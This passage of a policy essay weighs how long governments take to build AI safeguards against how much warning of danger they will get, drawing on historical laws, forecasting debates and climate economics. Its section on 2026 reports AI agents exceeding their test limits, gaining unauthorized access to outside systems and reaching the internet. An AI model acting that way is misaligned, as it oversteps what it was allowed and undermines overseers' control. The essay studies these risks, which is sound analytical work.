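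The institute was quick partly because it skipped most of the stages that slowed Brussels. It needed no act of Parliament, devised its own tests without waiting for an official standard, and faced no lawsuits because it could not compel anyone. The remaining stage was hiring, for which it had money, the prime minister's backing and a summit date to work toward. But it could test companies' models only if they agreed, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet let it examine new models before release. Britain's experience therefore shows how fast a government can acquire expertise, but provides much less evidence about how fast it can acquire authority.

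American presidents have acted with similar speed. Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led within days to the announcement of an American safety institute, the forerunner of CAISI. Because the order had been adopted without bargaining, Donald Trump could revoke it the same way, and he did so on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration has since turned toward oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, and that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A government may not need to wait for Congress while it has a cooperative industry and a determined executive.

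Legislatures can be just as quick after a shock. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and within a week the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page bailout proposal. President George W. Bush signed the resulting law, which authorized $700 billion, on 3 October, and the Treasury put money into the first large banks on 28 October. The whole process took six weeks, even though the House voted the bill down once. But Treasury staff had already written a contingency plan in April, nicknamed "Break the Glass", that set out the main options for rescuing the banks. The Federal Reserve and other agencies also already supervised the banks, knew their accounts and could move the money.

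New Zealand's response to the Christchurch mosque attacks shows that a government can ban weapons quickly and still lack the records to check compliance. A gunman murdered 51 people on 15 March 2019. On 10 April, Parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic weapons, and the ban took effect two days later. The police already licensed gun owners, a parliamentary committee had studied the gun laws in 2017, and Australia had carried out a similar ban and buyback in 1996. But New Zealand had no general register of guns, and estimates of how many weapons the ban covered ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000. When owners had handed in some 56,000, nobody could tell whether that was nearly all of them or about a quarter. Parliament voted for a register in 2020, and the register opened in June 2023, more than four years after the attack.

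These laws are a serious reason to doubt long estimates of L. They suggest that bargaining, which took most of the AI Act's first three years, can shrink to weeks once politicians are alarmed. Double counting is also a problem. Lead time starts with the decision to prepare, but much of a slow negotiation consists of people persuading each other to decide. A skeptic can reasonably say that this part belongs to the debate over the evidence, and that only the work left after persuasion succeeds should count in judging whether L exceeds W.

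If Congress took a month to pass the SAFE AI Act after an alarming event, and most of its safeguards could not start in less than 18 months, L would be 19 months, and a year of warning would leave those safeguards seven months late. The emergency power to halt a model would arrive in time, but officials would need evaluators to tell them which model to halt. If the government had already hired and trained evaluators and agreed on test methods, so that the measures needed only six months to start, L would fall to seven months and a year of warning would be enough. The rapid responses of 2008 and 2019 similarly drew on existing staff, plans and records, and New Zealand was slow where it had no records.

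Both laws also came after the harm. Congress acted in response to the collapse of Lehman, and New Zealand acted in response to the killing of 51 people. Legislating that quickly after a disaster is of little use if the first disaster is irreversible.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

An international body needs the agreement of many governments, so it may take longer to set up than a national regulator. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Governments approved its statute in October 1956, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being on 29 July 1957, three years and eight months after his proposal. While governments ratified the statute, a preparatory commission planned the agency's budget, program and headquarters so that the agency could begin work soon after the statute took effect.

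The agency took longer to become an effective inspector. In January 1961, more than seven years after the speech, its board approved the first system of safeguards, the checks meant to stop countries from diverting nuclear material to weapons. That system covered only smaller reactors. Inspection of all the nuclear material in a country came only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970.

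This case gives some support to long lead times, but it does not show how long it takes to prepare for an unproven capability. By 1953, atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and governments had tried and failed in 1946 to agree on international control. The weapon's danger was clear, but governments were divided over power and trust. If AI negotiations have the same difficulty, proof of danger may shorten them much less than proponents or skeptics expect. But Eisenhower's agency was also meant to spread civilian nuclear technology, and governments may agree faster on a body with a narrower job.

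### What the average leaves out

The three enacted AI laws in the table that impose new duties, the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, took about 39, 12 and 22 months from proposal to entry into force, assuming the RAISE Act starts on schedule. The average is about two years, but it depends heavily on which start and end dates are used. Counting SB 53 from the proposal of SB 1047, the bill it replaced, raises the average to 28 months. Also counting the EU AI Act until all of its rules apply, in August 2028, raises it to 44 months. Neither choice is plainly wrong, since someone who wants to know when protection begins needs a different end date from someone who wants to know how long a law takes to pass.

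Leaving out bills that fail makes lawmaking look faster than it is. SB 1047 has no completion date to put into an average, and the federal bills may never have one. A planner can infer from them only that the lead time exceeds the time elapsed so far. Emergency laws are an even more selective sample, because people forget the shocks that produced no law. Within five months of the December 2012 shooting that killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the US Senate rejected wider background checks for gun buyers. Congress passed no major gun law until 2022.

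Other choices bias the figures upward. The AI Act covers much of the economy in 27 countries, and most of its delay concerns rules on job applications, loans and product safety, which matter little for the dangers discussed here. The EU needed three years and nine months from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to reach its first enforcement step on general-purpose models, about a year and a half less than in the full chronology. A single country writing a narrow law on a handful of developers could surely act faster.

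Milder measures also tend to be quicker to put in place. SB 53 passed in months because it mainly requires companies to publish and report, and the British institute grew fast because companies could refuse to cooperate with it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks, a requirement of the kind that legislatures have passed quickly. None of these cases shows how long a government would need to build a regulator that can find a dangerous model and stop its release, because no legislature has yet finished building one.

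## How much warning there will be

Slow regulation matters only if the danger can arrive before the regulator is ready. The second premise of the lead-time argument is that persuasive evidence will come late. Nobody can measure how late for a harm that has not happened, so for years the debate relied on psychology, past technologies and lists of warning signs. In 2026, several AI incidents gave governments a reason to act and some months to do so.

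### The fire alarm and the smoke

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known argument that evidence of AGI's approach will come late. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Some researchers held that AGI was too distant for useful safety work. Yudkowsky replied that they were in effect proposing to wait for an unspecified event that would signal to everyone that it was time to begin, and that no such event would come.

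He began by arguing that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But everybody hears the alarm and knows that everybody else has heard it, so people can walk out without fear of looking foolish. He drew the point from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out questionnaires in a small room while the experimenters let in smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror for up to six minutes.

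| Who was in the room | How many reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 18 of 24 people |
| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 people |
| Three participants | 3 of 8 groups |

If people in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke as people sitting alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%. Yudkowsky's explanation was that each person tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, and saw only other people trying to look calm.

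Yudkowsky argued that AI would give many signs of approaching danger but no clear signal that it was time to act. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he ran the first one. Yudkowsky concluded that people often say "fifty years" only because they can't see how to do something, which feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Most people also know less than the leading project does, and they judge how hard a problem is by how hard it would be with today's tools.

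At one conference he asked a panel of AI experts, most of whom thought AGI very distant, to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence he got two answers. One was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles that require a machine to work out what a pronoun refers to. No machine reached that score within the two years, but within about another year language models were scoring around 90%.

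He thought that even a striking success would not settle the matter. The impressive tasks that AI masters first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, as with chess, so each success is partly a discovery that the task was easy. Experts who did say what would convince them named signs that would come too late, such as seeing for themselves how to build AGI. He also doubted that institutions able to ignore a danger thirty years away would respond well to an ambiguous sign that it was five years away.

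Forecasters could make no mistakes and still give no warning. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-twenty chance that somebody finds the last idea needed for a dangerous AI capability. The expected wait is twenty years, and it is still twenty years at the start of the year somebody finds it.

The smoke experiment supports less of this argument than Yudkowsky suggests. Its participants kept quiet about something any of them could have checked by asking. AI experts have argued in public for years and given their reasons, and hidden alarm cannot explain disagreement between people who sincerely believe different things. Participants who had not reported the smoke also told Latané and Darley afterward that they had decided it was not a fire, but perhaps steam or vapor from the air conditioning. Their companions' calm seems to have changed what they believed as well as whether they dared to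 act.

Crowds don't always prevent action, either. The podcast Skeptoid describes a later study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places. Somebody stepped in about 90% of the time, and most often when the crowd was largest. But AI risk is more like smoke from a vent, which is harder to recognize than a fight.

The historical examples are selective too. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion power within two decades, and people who prepared for it had to wait much longer. Bad forecasting makes W uncertain, which is enough for the lead-time argument, but it does not make W short. W also starts when the evidence persuades decision-makers, who need not wait for everyone to agree. California, for example, passed SB 53 while experts were still far from consensus.

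### Milestones as warnings

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, took the opposite view in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* (2020). He thought people should ask what would alert them to the approach of superintelligence instead of speculating endlessly about it. He proposed four "canaries", named after the birds that miners carried to detect bad air. One was AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a learner driver does when deciding to practice parking and working out what went wrong. The others were cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors that can handle whole cases, and an assistant such as Alexa holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Alexa had no answer when Etzioni told it that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag and asked what to do.

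He did not count victories at games as canaries, because people had framed the problem and designed the solution. Once a canary collapsed, he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Until then, he considered the subject a distraction from existing problems such as biased credit scoring and AI's effects on employment. He also rejected the idea that a large enough catastrophe deserves planning however improbable it is. He said this reasoning, like Pascal's wager on the existence of God, can justify almost anything, including contradictory precautions.

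This position is more useful than a bare "not yet" because it commits the skeptic to signs that anyone can look for. Its weak point is the word "ample", since Etzioni estimated neither how much time would remain after the signs appeared nor how long preparation would take. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, an online post, reprints his article with a critic's replies. The critic agreed that several of the canaries would mean human-level AI was close, but asked why anyone should wait until then to begin work that might take many years. The critic also answered the point about Pascal, saying that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon was far higher than the chance of a house fire, which people routinely insure against.

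Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, replaced one expert's list with a method. They complained that surveys of AI dates show neither why experts disagree nor what would change their minds. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask specialists about limits they know at first hand. Machine-learning researchers describe what their methods can't do, and psychologists describe the human abilities that machines lack. Each limit becomes a milestone.
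2. Have the experts draw a graph of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A allows progress on B.
3. Choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, or those that block the only route to something important.

*Artificial Canaries* reports a trial of its method based on interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning from matching an average adult at economically relevant tasks. The researchers drew the graph themselves, and it gave three candidate canaries: variable binding (roughly, the ability to represent separate things separately and recombine them), flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen, such as intentions. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes some delay between milestones, and that passing a canary might instead lead to very rapid progress.

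The delay would also have to be long. Suppose one step remains after a canary collapses, and each year there is a 10% chance that somebody takes it. The average warning is ten years, but a government that needs five years to prepare and starts then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being late. Reducing that chance to 10% would require an average warning of almost 50 years.

One of Etzioni's warning signs, AI that can hold a conversation, has plainly appeared. ChatGPT could discuss almost any subject in 2022, and Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models in 2025. Self-driving cars, another of the signs, have appeared in some places. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and Kusano and colleagues at the company reported in 2025 that its cars had about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. But the service runs only in cities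 that Waymo has prepared for. Google's medical system AMIE did better than primary-care doctors on most measures in a 2025 study, though only in typed consultations with actors playing patients. Another sign is AI that formulates its own learning problems. OpenAI's "research intern" runs experiments but still depends on people for most of the high-level planning.

The warning milestones that Cremer and Whittlestone call canaries are harder to check. They expected variable binding to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning, both of which language models now have. Either the models passed that milestone without anyone agreeing that they had, or AI never needed variable binding in the form they described. Both possibilities are bad for a warning system. A milestone defined by what happens inside a machine may be useless as a warning even if it is scientifically the right one.

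People did respond to ChatGPT, a milestone that everyone could see. Within about a year of its release, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, Britain had set up its taskforce, and EU legislators had agreed on rules for general-purpose models. This counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that nobody would be able to voice alarm without embarrassment. He was closer to right in expecting the argument to continue. In 2017 he imagined future skeptics pointing out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation, and today's skeptics make the same kind of argument about open-ended work.

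Etzioni's claim of "ample time" is still untested because human-level AI in his sense has not arrived. But four years after his warning sign about conversation appeared, the work he expected to follow is far from done. Cotra observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

### Adaptation buffers

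Misuse by criminals or terrorists may come with more dependable warning. The most capable models are expensive to build, so a dangerous ability usually appears first at a few companies and later becomes cheap enough for almost anyone. Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, called this interval an adaptation buffer. During it, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare, for example by training power grid operators, stockpiling protective equipment, or building better systems for detecting disease.

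Toner proposed the idea as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She argued that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls so fast that controls would have to become ever more invasive while working less and less well. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had likewise urged governments to reduce the harm done by a given ability at a given level of spread, because restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Toner wrote that companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a particular ability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting abilities earlier, so that defenders start sooner.

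At the end of 2026, the buffer between closed models gaining an ability and downloadable models matching it looks short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. On Epoch AI's estimate, if a government responded to a new hacking ability with measures that take 18 months to start, the measures would begin about a year after anyone could download a model with that ability. Repairing known flaws in important software is quicker and might fit within the buffer.

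These figures only approximate the buffer Toner described. They start from a model's public release, but companies test their strongest models internally before then, so defenders could have extra months if companies shared their findings. The figures also end when a model can be downloaded, but a very large model needs expensive hardware to run. Toner wrote in 2025 that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. The buffer may therefore last months against a well-funded group and considerably longer against a lone amateur. It could also end suddenly if somebody found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

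Toner limited the argument to misuse. She wrote that societies have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. If the danger is that a company loses control of its own most advanced model, the harm could begin before anyone else has a copy, which would leave no buffer.

### The response to the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies and institutes disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond the limits of their tests and, in some cases, gained access to other organizations' computers. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human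 extinction. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that his departure had drawn widespread attention to AI safety, and described a struggle to turn the warnings into action.

Some of the evidence had existed for months before anyone saw it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 test records. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting records to share with an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A company cannot be persuaded by an incident it hasn't noticed, so the delay of about seven months shortened any warning the January case could have given.

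Disclosure did not end the argument, and three writers drew conflicting lessons from the same few months. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objected that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures the real issues. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction by AI a story imposed by the industry. Miotti (2026), by contrast, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot.

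Despite the attention advanced AI was getting, Congress had still passed none of its bills on it by early December. The European Commission and the White House had put pressure on developers without new legislation. The clearest increase in effort was inside the companies. OpenAI had expanded its safety work, partly because of the July incident, and Anthropic had promised outside evaluators more access.

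Five months is a short trial, and part of it fell in an American election season. The incidents also did limited damage, unlike the bank failure and the massacre that produced laws within weeks in 2008 and 2019. Still, warning time evidently differs between decision-makers. OpenAI stopped some training within weeks in response to the incidents, but Congress had not passed a law after five months. A plan that depends on legislation has to use the legislature's warning time, which may be much shorter than the company's.

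The tests that might give earlier notice are also in doubt. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. The reviewers, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

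That doubt makes a reassuring result much less valuable. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the review would report "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, a "low" result reduces the 20% only to about 18%. A skeptic can add that a "high" result from such a review would also be weak evidence.

Companies have tried to solve the problem by setting warning thresholds in advance. Anthropic has them for abilities such as automating AI research, and its *Risk Report* (2026) records that it had revised that threshold since the previous edition. The report also lists among the limits of its assessment the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written after a second review with much more access, agreed that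 the risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even specialists with private data could not say for certain whether a threshold set in advance had been crossed.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), Geoffrey Irving argued that this kind of uncertainty is the main reason to act. Irving was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute and now holds that post at Resolution, a research nonprofit. He put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%, and explained that he meant this imprecise figure to convey that several of the most basic disputes about AI were unresolved. He did not expect people to resolve them until it was too late to change course, so he called for a pause in AI development now. In an interview with Tom Reed, he said he expected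 full superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

On that forecast, W could hardly exceed the time it takes to pass most laws. But Irving's conclusion goes further than the lead-time argument, which supports starting preparations but doesn't settle whether anyone should stop. A pause affects the other side of the comparison, because one that begins after the evidence has arrived postpones the harm and lengthens W by as long as it lasts. It also sacrifices far more than early research does if the skeptics are right, and disagreement among experts is not evidence that the true risk is near 50%. Irving himself pointed out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that it is hard to rely on companies' promises to pause if others do, because keeping them requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which they tend not to do.

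## Deciding before the facts are known: what climate economics found

A government that cannot tell whether its warning time will exceed its lead time still has to choose a first step. Economists have studied this choice most thoroughly for climate change. Nobody in 1990 knew how much damage warming would do or what it would cost to prevent, but governments could expect to learn more and revise their policies. Economists asked how much that expectation should change the first step, and some have since built similar models of when to slow or regulate AI.

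### Act-then-learn

In *Buying Greenhouse Insurance* (1992), Alan Manne and Richard Richels assumed a 60% chance that the world would need no limit on carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, and divided the other 40% between two targets for cutting them. Ha-Duong explains in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (1998) that this approach compares two cases. In act-then-learn, a government takes a first step under uncertainty and revises its policy once it learns the facts. In learn-then-act, it knows the facts before it takes the first step.

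For Manne and Richels, learn-then-act was a benchmark in which knowledge arrives immediately and at no cost. Later writers, including Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, use the phrase for a policy of delaying sacrifices until better information arrives. Under that policy, unlike in the benchmark, harm can build up and chances to act can pass during the wait.

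Suppose there is a 20% chance of severe harm. A hedge, meaning a limited precaution taken before the facts are clear, costs $10 billion now. If the harm turns out to be severe, the government will have to take late action, which costs $100 billion without the hedge and $40 billion with it. Otherwise it will not need to do anything more.

| Plan | Cost if no severe harm (80%) | Cost if severe harm (20%) | Expected cost |
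|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hedge | $0 | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Hedge | $10 billion | $50 billion | $18 billion |
| Know first, then hedge only if necessary | $0 | $50 billion | $10 billion |

Hedging is the better first step, even though there is an 80% chance that the government will wish it had saved the money. Learning the answer before deciding would cut the expected cost by another $8 billion. Economists call this saving the expected value of perfect information. It is the most the government should pay for a study that would settle the question in advance.

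If the probability of severe harm is p, the expected cost is 10 + 40p billion dollars with the hedge and 100p billion without it, so hedging pays when p is more than one in six. A skeptic who puts p at 10% should refuse this hedge, because it would raise her expected cost from $10 billion to $14 billion. If the hedge cost only $3 billion, it would pay at any probability above 5%, so she should buy it.

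Whether a government should wait depends on when the facts arrive. If they arrive while there is still time to put the hedge in place, a government that waits does as well as one that knew from the start, and its expected cost is $10 billion. But if the hedge takes five years and the facts arrive two years before the harm, waiting is the same as not hedging and costs $20 billion. The value of information is a reason to wait only if the warning time, W, exceeds the time the hedge takes, L. Otherwise it is a reason to pay for research that might produce the facts sooner.

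### Two kinds of irreversibility

*Uncertainty is the Friend of Delay*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues for waiting by imagining a hundred doors. You can enter any of them, but leaving is difficult, and over time you learn a little about what is behind each one. If the rooms may differ greatly, you should wait. The post recommends delaying major decisions on global warming if knowledge of the problem and its solutions is growing faster than the danger. The evidence dilemma suggests that knowledge may well not outpace the danger in the case of AI.

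The doors also leave out the possibility that waiting does irreversible harm. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that if people expect to know more later, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues anything they could not get back, because it omits the value of keeping the choice open. Economists call this quasi-option value. Ha-Duong gives the traditional example of a hydroelectric dam that would flood a beautiful valley. Nobody could restore the valley or recover the money spent on the dam, so both kinds of irreversibility are reasons to wait before building.

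A government that delays climate policy avoids spending money it might regret, but in the meantime the world emits CO2 that will remain in the atmosphere for centuries. It cannot avoid both risks, because protecting the climate requires spending that money. Preparing for dangerous AI involves a similar trade-off, since a government cannot recover what it spends on a regulator that proves unnecessary.

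The MIT economist Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, gives an example in which the decision to act now or wait depends on how long CO2 stays in the atmosphere. A government can spend 6% of GDP now to cut emissions by 80%, and it faces the same choice again in 40 years. CO2 is equally likely to do serious damage or none, and the government learns which before the second choice. If half of today's CO2 leaves the atmosphere in the meantime, cutting emissions now reduces expected later losses from 11.5% of GDP to 7%. That saves 4.5%, which is less than the 6% cost, so the government should wait. If none of the CO2 leaves, expected losses fall from 16% to 8.5%, and the 7.5% saving justifies acting now. Pindyck says that nobody knows enough about the climate to tell which kind of irreversibility dominates in reality.

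He adds that uncertainty is itself a reason to act early, because damage probably rises faster than temperature. In an illustration with made-up damage figures, two degrees of warming would cost 4% of GDP and four degrees would cost 14%. An even chance of no warming or four degrees also averages two degrees of warming, but it would cost 7% of GDP on average. People who dislike risk would pay more than 7% to avoid that gamble.

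Neither result depends on learning. The insurance example involves no learning, and in the example with two choices, the government's best first step would be the same even if it never found out how harmful CO2 was.

### When future learning changes today's choice

Economists isolate the effect of learning by comparing act-then-learn with a case in which the government never learns the facts. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the effect can go in either direction. Gollier and colleagues restate his result for a good that may turn out to be harmful. Let j(c, p) be the highest future welfare that people can expect if they consume c today and later hold beliefs p about the danger. The slope of j with respect to c is the change in future welfare from one more unit of consumption today. The prospect of better information lowers the best level of consumption today if this slope is a concave function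 of p, and raises it if the slope is convex in p.

This is because information spreads out people's later beliefs. Someone who now gives severe harm a 20% chance may later give it 2% or 90%, depending on what she learns. When the slope is concave in these beliefs, spreading them out lowers its average, which makes an extra unit of consumption today less attractive. Epstein's condition is exact but often hard to apply, because in many models of accumulating pollution the slope is neither concave nor convex throughout.

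Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, proved a simpler result. Let x₁ and x₂ be emissions in two successive periods, and let C₂ be the total cost in the second period, including damage from the climate. If

∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0

then the best choice of x₁ is the same whether or not the government will learn the facts before it chooses x₂.

Under this equation, emissions today do not change the marginal cost of later emissions, which is the cost of emitting one more ton. C₂ is then the sum of one part that depends only on x₁ and another that depends only on x₂. Learning helps the government choose x₂, but that choice does not affect the part that depends on x₁. Today's emissions may still do great damage, and the government should count that damage in full whether or not it expects to know more later.

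Future learning can therefore change today's choice only if that choice alters later marginal costs, and even then it may not, as in Pindyck's example. Early preparation for dangerous AI usually does alter later costs, since that is much of its purpose.

Whether the prospect of learning more is a reason to do more or less now depends on which mistake people would regret more. According to Webster, those who expect mild damage but see a small chance of severe damage would mostly regret having done too little, so the prospect of learning is a reason for them to do more now. Those who expect severe damage but see a small chance that it will be mild would mostly regret wasted effort, so it is a reason for them to do less. The prospect of better evidence may therefore give a moderate skeptic more reason than a confident pessimist to increase what she does today, though she may still do less in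 total.

### Why the models found so little

In the climate models of the 1990s, learning had almost no effect on the first step. Charles Kolstad (1996) and Alistair and David Ulph (1997) explained that the irreversibility of emissions would matter only if damage proved so severe that people wanted to take CO2 back out of the air, which did not happen in their models. Kolstad added that CO2 decays so slowly that one period's emissions have little influence on the total. Economists did find small effects. Learning favored somewhat larger cuts in William Nordhaus's model, while the Ulphs found that it usually favored smaller ones.

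Webster offered another explanation, that the models left out most of the ways one period's choice changes the next period's marginal costs. He tested this on a detailed MIT model of the economy and climate, in which the best first step was to do nothing, whether or not the facts became known later. Lengthening the first period from ten years to forty, or changing the discount rate, almost never made the best first step depend on whether learning was expected. Learning did matter when he assumed an 85% chance that the climate was highly sensitive, an 85% chance that the oceans absorbed heat and carbon slowly, and at least a 95% chance of high damage costs, but these probabilities were far from what experts believed.

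Webster then assumed that early limits on emissions would make later cuts cheaper by encouraging better technology. Under that assumption, learning changed the best first step over a wide range of probabilities. It favored stricter limits when the chance of high damage was moderate and looser limits when that chance was high. He concluded that economists could not yet use such models to dismiss the effect of learning, because the models omitted the interactions that would produce it.

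Ha-Duong found a larger effect by comparing early cuts with two decades of delay. In his central case, early cuts cost 0.51% of a year's world output more than delay if the government ignored future learning, but only 0.26% more if it accounted for it. In all ten sets of assumptions he tried, learning never changed which choice was better, but it reduced the cost of making the wrong one, whether that was acting early or delaying. This should somewhat reassure both sides, but only where a government can still correct its mistake once it knows the facts.

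### If governments cannot change course

Most of these models assume that a government can change its policy as much as the facts require. Webster (2008), in *Incorporating Path Dependency into Decision-Analytic Methods*, dropped that assumption. Political scientists call policy path dependent when early choices make some later choices cheaper or politically easier, and others harder. Webster compared climate policy to free trade, which governments began negotiating in earnest in 1947 and were still far from achieving fifty years later.

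In Webster's model, governments set one policy for 2010 to 2030, learn all the facts in 2030, and then set a policy for the rest of the century. Without path dependence, the best carbon price in the first period was zero. Webster then added a cost that grew with the square of the difference between the two policies. Even when this cost was slight, the best initial price rose to $5 per ton of carbon. In another version, later governments might stay close to the policy they inherited even if a very different one would be better. That version gave similar results, and often higher prices.

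In the model, a price of $5 per ton of carbon, or about $1.40 per ton of CO2, cut emissions in 2030 by about 5% and consumption by 0.05%. Path dependence therefore changed the best initial policy from doing nothing to making a modest start. But when Webster halved the assumed cost of cutting emissions, the best initial price was high without path dependence, and path dependence lowered it. A government that will find it hard to change course should avoid extreme policies in either direction, so the result supports neither strict early rules for AI nor having no rules.

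The main weakness is that the strength of path dependence is an assumption. Webster acknowledged having little guidance on how large to make the penalty for changing policy. When he let governments revise their policy again in 2050, weak path dependence no longer justified an initial carbon price. The emergency laws of 2008 and 2019 also show that legislatures sometimes change course within weeks.

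Path dependence also made information less valuable, because a government can't act on what it learns if it can't change course. Perfect information was worth $79 billion in the basic model and about half as much when path dependence was strongest. Webster pointed out that even the larger figure could not be used to decide whether to delay, because it measured the benefit of knowing the facts at the start.

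### Precaution and attitudes to risk

Under the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Gollier and colleagues asked when economic theory supports a related rule, that a society should take more precaution now if it expects science to improve. They found that even a very cautious society might not want to follow that rule.

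Better information has two opposing effects in their model. It lets people match their later consumption to the true danger, which makes them better off on average. Expecting this, they worry less about the future and consume more of the risky good today. But information also makes their later exposure to the risk vary with what they learn, and prudent people consume less today when their future is less predictable.

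Economists measure both attitudes from a utility function v, which gives the satisfaction people get from consumption. Absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. Better information justifies more precaution today only if

P > 2A

This condition is also sufficient if the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes. For the utility functions that economists use most, which have constant relative risk aversion γ, the condition requires γ to be below 1. Pindyck estimates from financial markets and data on saving that society's γ is between 2 and 5. If he is right, the prospect of better science is a reason for less precaution now, at least in this model.

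The two effects cancel out at γ = 1, where utility is logarithmic. Many climate models, including those of Nordhaus and of Manne and Richels, used logarithmic utility, and Gollier and colleagues suggest this is another reason learning had so little effect in them.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, the prospect of better information cut optimal consumption today from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not undo past consumption. With γ = 2, irreversibility and the attitude to risk had opposing effects, and the overall effect was ambiguous.

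These results concern only the effect of expecting to learn more, and they do not mean that risk-averse people should ignore a danger. A society with a γ of 3 would still pay more than a risk-neutral one to insure against disaster. The danger itself would give it a reason to act early, whether or not it expected better evidence.

### How slowly the facts arrive

The theory so far mostly assumes that the facts become known on a set date. Climate scientists waited decades for a more precise estimate of one of the most important numbers in their field, climate sensitivity, which is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2 in the atmosphere. An American scientific panel estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2014. Pindyck compared the best estimates in 131 studies and found that they varied slightly more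 from 2010 onward than before. The IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C in 2021.

Scientists learned a great deal in those decades, but much of it explained why the number was so hard to pin down. Warming sets off feedbacks, such as the melting of ice that would have reflected sunlight. In a simple model, sensitivity is

S = S₀/(1 − f)

where S₀ is the sensitivity without feedbacks and f is their combined strength. When f is close to 1, a small error in f becomes a large error in S. Pindyck gives the example of raising f from 0.92 to 0.98, which quadruples the warming.

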